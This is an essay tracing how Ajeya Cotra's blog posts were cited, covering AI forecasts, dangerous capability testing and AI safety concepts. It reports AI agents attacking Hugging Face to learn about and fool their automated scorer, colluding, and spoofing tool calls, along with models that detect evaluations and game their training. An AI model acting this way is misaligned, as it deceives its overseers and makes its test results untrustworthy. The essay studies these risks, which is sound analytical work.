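Cotra's 24-hour forecast was too low. METR warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, then published an update with longer tasks in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information's coverage of this update, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which was Cotra's 80th percentile in January. At that rate of doubling, a five-hour horizon in late November 2025 would grow to about 65 hours by the end of 2026. So her March guess was probably too high, and the simple trends in her footnotes would have been more accurate than both of her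 forecasts.

These horizons are less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that treats every doubling as the same amount of progress.

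Cotra did better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. She extended its recent trend to predict a rise from 154 to 169. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and two newer models have since taken the top places. She was too cautious about mathematics, where she thought AI probably still wouldn't be able to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference would publish. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and has helped solve long-standing open problems.

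The best evidence on automated research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This speedup is also far from meeting Cotra's definition, since a company could double its speed with AI and still stop making progress without its researchers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard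 Epoch expects of its employees.

| Forecast for 31 December 2026 | Cotra in January | Evidence by early December | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 24 hours (15 to 40) | About a working week (Faisal) | Too low |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | At least 166 (Lee) | Close, but still open |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion ($60 billion to $300 billion) | Depends on December revenue | Open |
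| Americans who name technology as the most important issue | 2% (1% to 7%) | Depends on December polling | Open |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4 points (−10 to +8) | Depends on polling near the end of the year | Open |
| AI writes a top-level mathematics or theoretical computer science paper from scratch | Probably not | AI has helped to solve long-standing open problems (OpenAI) | Almost certainly wrong |
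| Near-full automation of AI research | 10% | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before (Mowshowitz) | Open, but unlikely |
| AI better than the top human expert in every field | 5% | No model met Epoch AI's employee standard (Hong) | Open, but very unlikely |
| AI that could survive and grow without humans | 2.5% | Cotra's main route to this required the milestone above | Open, but very unlikely |
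| Permanent loss of control over AI | 0.5% | Cotra's main route to this required automated AI research by mid-year | Open, but very unlikely |

Cotra also listed nine other tasks, such as organising a child's birthday party (which she thought AI would probably manage) and a wedding for 100 guests (which she thought it wouldn't). She planned to settle the ones that are hard to test by asking friends who understand current AI well.

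Some critics doubt that time horizons are a good guide to automation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google about tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This weakens the case for treating rapid growth in METR's measurements as a sign that AI research is close to full automation. It doesn't make the 24-hour forecast any more accurate, because that forecast was explicitly about METR's measurements.

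## Who cited the blog, and for what

Some writers cite a Planned Obsolescence post for its own argument, which is direct evidence that the blog influenced them. Others cite one of Cotra's longer reports for an idea she later restated on the blog, or interview her about her research and mention the blog in passing. Those citations and interviews show that people take Cotra seriously, but they probably would have without the blog.

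Journalists seem to have rarely cited the blog. Five searches of recent news for Cotra and the blog turned up only one article, from September 2026, that cites a post. The searches didn't cover the press from 2023 to 2025 or Piper's own articles, where early mentions are most likely.

### Situational awareness and the training game

Two of the launch posts are about terms that AI safety researchers now use routinely. "Situational awareness" is an AI system's understanding of what it is, how people train and evaluate it, and how its actions can affect the world. A system "plays the training game" if it uses this understanding to get as much reward as it can, whether or not that is what its developers intended. Cotra argued in the posts that training encourages both.

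She explained how this might work in a talk, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*. A system might guess that its developers have hired crowd workers to compare its answers, and that these workers will prefer answers that fit their idea of how an AI should behave. At the time, she thought AI systems had only the "first inklings" of situational awareness, such as knowing that they were supposed to say they were machine learning models.

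Cotra had used both terms before the blog launched, in her 2022 report *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which described how AI trained with human feedback on many different tasks could end up taking over. She thought such training was the most straightforward way to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. The report's appendices, on the blog Cold Takes, follow an imaginary company called Magma and its model, Alex. Alex may get chances to increase its reward that would bring a heavy penalty if Magma found out later. But such chances may be rare, and Alex may find it easier to maximise its reward in more "normal" ways, which would still involve a lot of manipulation. This was one of Cotra's reasons for expecting Alex to play the training game.

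Later writers have mostly gone back to Cotra's 2022 report. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith credited it for the terminology in his own 2023 report on scheming AIs, which are AIs that play the training game to gain power later. The launch posts were already online, but the 2022 report was the natural source to cite because it came first and is far more detailed. LessWrong's topic page *Situational Awareness* also takes its definition from Cotra. In Cotra's 2026 post about the attack on Hugging Face, the words "full-blown AI takeover" link to the 2022 report rather than to anything from 2023.

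Researchers have since found behaviour much like what Cotra described. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models reason about what "the grader wants" during testing and search for files with names like "grader.py". The rate at which models showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. Removing this awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour, so a model's good behaviour in a test may partly depend on its awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn concluded that training gaming, once theoretical, had become real, since models also reason about how they are rewarded during training. This is good evidence for Cotra's argument, but it doesn't show whether anyone learned the argument from the blog. Some people may well have learned it there, since the posts take minutes to read and the report takes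 hours, but readers who pick up a term this way seldom cite the source.

### Righetti's posts on dangerous capability tests

The use of Luca Righetti's two guest posts is easier to trace because he made his argument on the blog itself. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti (2024) noted that AI systems already scored in the top 1% of contestants on Biology Olympiad tests. Some people took this as a sign that AI could soon help terrorists start a deadly epidemic, while others thought the tests only measured how well AI could repeat what it had learned. Righetti wanted companies to spend less time proving that current AIs are safe and more time working out how to tell whether future ones are dangerous.

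A harder test could compare people who have help from an AI with a control group without it. On LessWrong, someone asked what it would mean if both groups often succeeded. Righetti replied that this would be bad, but that the AI wouldn't be making the difference, so safeguards on AI models probably wouldn't be the way to reduce the risk.

The second post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (Righetti, 2024), examined OpenAI's evidence about the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons risk of its o1-preview model. OpenAI had rated the risk "medium" because the model was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. A "high" rating would have meant that the model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training, and OpenAI's voluntary commitments would have required it to add safeguards before release.

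OpenAI ruled out "high" on the grounds that a novice would still need hands-on laboratory skills, which the model couldn't replace. But it released o1-preview before finishing the laboratory test that was meant to study this directly, and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti argued that such a test is good evidence of safety only if two things are true:

- The test is clearly easier than helping a novice in a real laboratory.
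- The model clearly fails it.

A test can show that a model wouldn't be a useful tutor only if the test is no harder than the real task and the model does badly on it. A model could fail a harder test and still be a useful tutor, and doing well on an easy test doesn't settle whether it would be one. Righetti didn't think any of OpenAI's three tests clearly met both conditions.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Problem |
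|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 74.5%, or 81% for the final version | About 79%, with Google | The model did about as well as experts |
| Gryphon (knowledge that published papers leave out) | 69.1% | Not reported | Nobody outside could tell whether the model failed |
| Cloning Scenarios (predicting the results of multi-step experiments) | 39.4% | 60%, with special software | The model did worse than experts, but the test may be harder than the real task |

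The expert score on ProtocolQA came from the people who made the test, and OpenAI hadn't mentioned it. Righetti pointed out that hard multiple-choice tests often contain faulty questions. On one well-known science benchmark, only 74% of the questions had uncontroversially correct answers. If the Gryphon test had similar flaws, o1-preview, which scored 69%, might already have matched the experts.

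The third test shows a clear gap, but its makers designed it to measure help for professional biologists, not the risk of misuse. The model also had to answer each question in one go, while a real user could break the problem into pieces. This can matter a lot. In an earlier OpenAI test, novices raised their scores from 20–30% to 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, although GPT-4o seemed to score close to zero on its own. (Righetti noted that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the scoring in between.) But when the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models access to biology software, it saw no clear effect on the cloning test.

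Righetti couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he didn't know whether OpenAI could tell either. He gave the company credit for publishing enough to let him check, which many of its competitors did not. His employer, Open Philanthropy, had funded both ProtocolQA and the cloning test. This probably didn't bias him much, since he criticised what OpenAI inferred from the tests more than the tests themselves.

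A LessWrong commenter who had made a similar benchmark, BioLP-bench, also noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored similarly on ProtocolQA (48% and 53%) but not on BioLP-bench (7.1% and 17%). The commenter worried that with results this different, at least one of the tests might be measuring something other than laboratory troubleshooting. Someone replied that BioLP-bench might be twice as hard, since o1-preview and human experts both scored about half as much on it as on ProtocolQA. That would explain o1-preview's scores but not the gap between Claude and GPT-4o.

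Another commenter found Righetti's two conditions still useful for assessing the safety reports that companies published in 2025. A later LessWrong post criticising how AI companies had handled such risks recommended his analysis as further reading. Both cite the blog's own argument, but they come from the forum where the post was already available.

Nobody answered for OpenAI in the LessWrong thread. In June 2025, the company's executives told Axios that they expected upcoming models to reach the "high" level and that OpenAI was stepping up its testing (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). The increased testing fits what Righetti had asked for, but the company had been planning laboratory tests before he wrote, and more capable models would have required more testing anyway.

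His conditions only help test the claim that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris predicted that such "inability arguments" would fail within a year. Once a model can do dangerous things, its developer has to show that monitoring and other countermeasures would stop it from doing them, and a harder biology test can't show that.

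### The Hugging Face post

Other writers have most visibly used the August 2026 post about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Cotra listed five things she had been wrong about when the investigation began, including the number of agents. She had also seen reports that the agents were "leaving notes" for one another, but assumed the reports were garbled or that agents had occasionally come across each other's files. The main message board alone turned out to hold over 70,000 messages and files from less than a week.

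She had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, too. But they had already found a way to work out the answer to any task in it, and believed that the automated scorer would check whether they had done so honestly. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn more about the scorer so they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained "spoofed tool calls", where an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

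Moody (2026) wrote about the incident for the news site Techdirt in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, the only press article the searches found. Moody went through all five of Cotra's surprises and quoted her at length. Moody opens by complaining that talk of agents going "rogue" makes them sound too human, but found it hard to describe the agents' sacrifices in any other way.

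Most of what Moody took from the post is a readable selection from METR's much longer report, and he introduced Cotra as one of that report's authors. He also quoted her judgement that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier. He quoted her view that another jump of this size could motivate agents to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they would probably be capable of it within six months. She gave these as her personal views, so here Moody was relying on the blog as well as METR.

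A week later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the dangers of superhuman AI with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They wrote that people had learned in August that things were "much worse" than the first announcements had implied. They linked "we learned" to METR's report and "much worse" to Cotra's post, so they used the report for the facts and the blog for how bad they were. Their article got 526 karma on LessWrong, but a link on two words probably sent few of its readers to the post.

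### Six milestones for AI automation

Another forecaster has made more substantial use of the blog by borrowing a definition from *Six milestones for AI automation*, a 2026 post by Cotra. In it, she argues that "powerful AI" is too vague for short-term forecasts, because a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years.

Her milestones depend on what would happen to a sector if all the humans or all the AIs in it disappeared. Let Y(H, A) be the sector's rate of output or progress with humans H and AI systems A, and write 0 where one of them is missing. Then her three thresholds are roughly:

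- **Adequacy**, Y(0, A) > 0: the AIs can make at least some progress alone.
- **Parity**, Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0): losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the humans.
- **Supremacy**, Y(0, A) > Y(H, A): the humans are only getting in the way, as they now would in chess.

Tractors are extremely useful, but farming hasn't reached adequacy because they would stand still without people. At parity, people may still be better than AI at many important tasks, so losing those people would slow the work down a lot. Cotra applied the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants, giving six milestones.

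She thought AI research probably hadn't reached adequacy yet. She expected AI agents to get stuck within weeks if they replaced all the researchers, but she wasn't sure, and she doubted that anyone would notice when AI research did reach adequacy. No company would hand its research to AIs that could only just manage it. Parity would also be hard to observe, since no company is likely to fire everyone to test for it. The milestones clarify what forecasters disagree about, but it may be hard to tell afterwards who was right.

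The forecaster who borrowed "parity" works at Redwood Research, and made one change to it. Instead of imagining the loss of all AI, the Redwood version imagines going back to the AI of 2020. This makes the comparison easier to picture, because 2020 is a world that people remember. The author then set out their own forecasts next to Cotra's:

| Milestone | Cotra's median | Redwood author's median |
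|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| Parity in AI production (for Redwood, also in winning wars) | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 |

Redwood's milestone requires more, so the second row isn't a like-for-like comparison. The author also warned against subtracting one median from another to find the expected wait between two milestones. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, so the difference between the medians is larger than the median wait.

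### Podcasts and interviews

The clearest podcast mention came in 2023, during the blog's first months, when 80,000 Hours interviewed Cotra about how people might accidentally teach AI to deceive them. In the introduction, the host told listeners about the blog she wrote with Piper and gave its address. That must have helped listeners find the blog, but the host didn't use any particular post to make a point.

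80,000 Hours opened its later interview with Cotra, recorded two years after her last post of 2023, with a chapter on her "strong track record for identifying key AI issues". That track record includes her long reports as well as the blog. Dwarkesh Patel mentions METR's report but not the blog in the introduction to his interview about Hugging Face.

A debate in the magazine *Asterisk* is a harder case, because the magazine introduced Cotra as a METR researcher but the debate was about an idea she had put forward on the blog. In *Self-sufficient AI*, she had proposed watching for a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without people, which she thought was plausible within five to ten years. In the debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thought this might never happen. He and Cotra discussed the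 limits of humanoid robots and the practical knowledge that factory workers never write down, among other obstacles.
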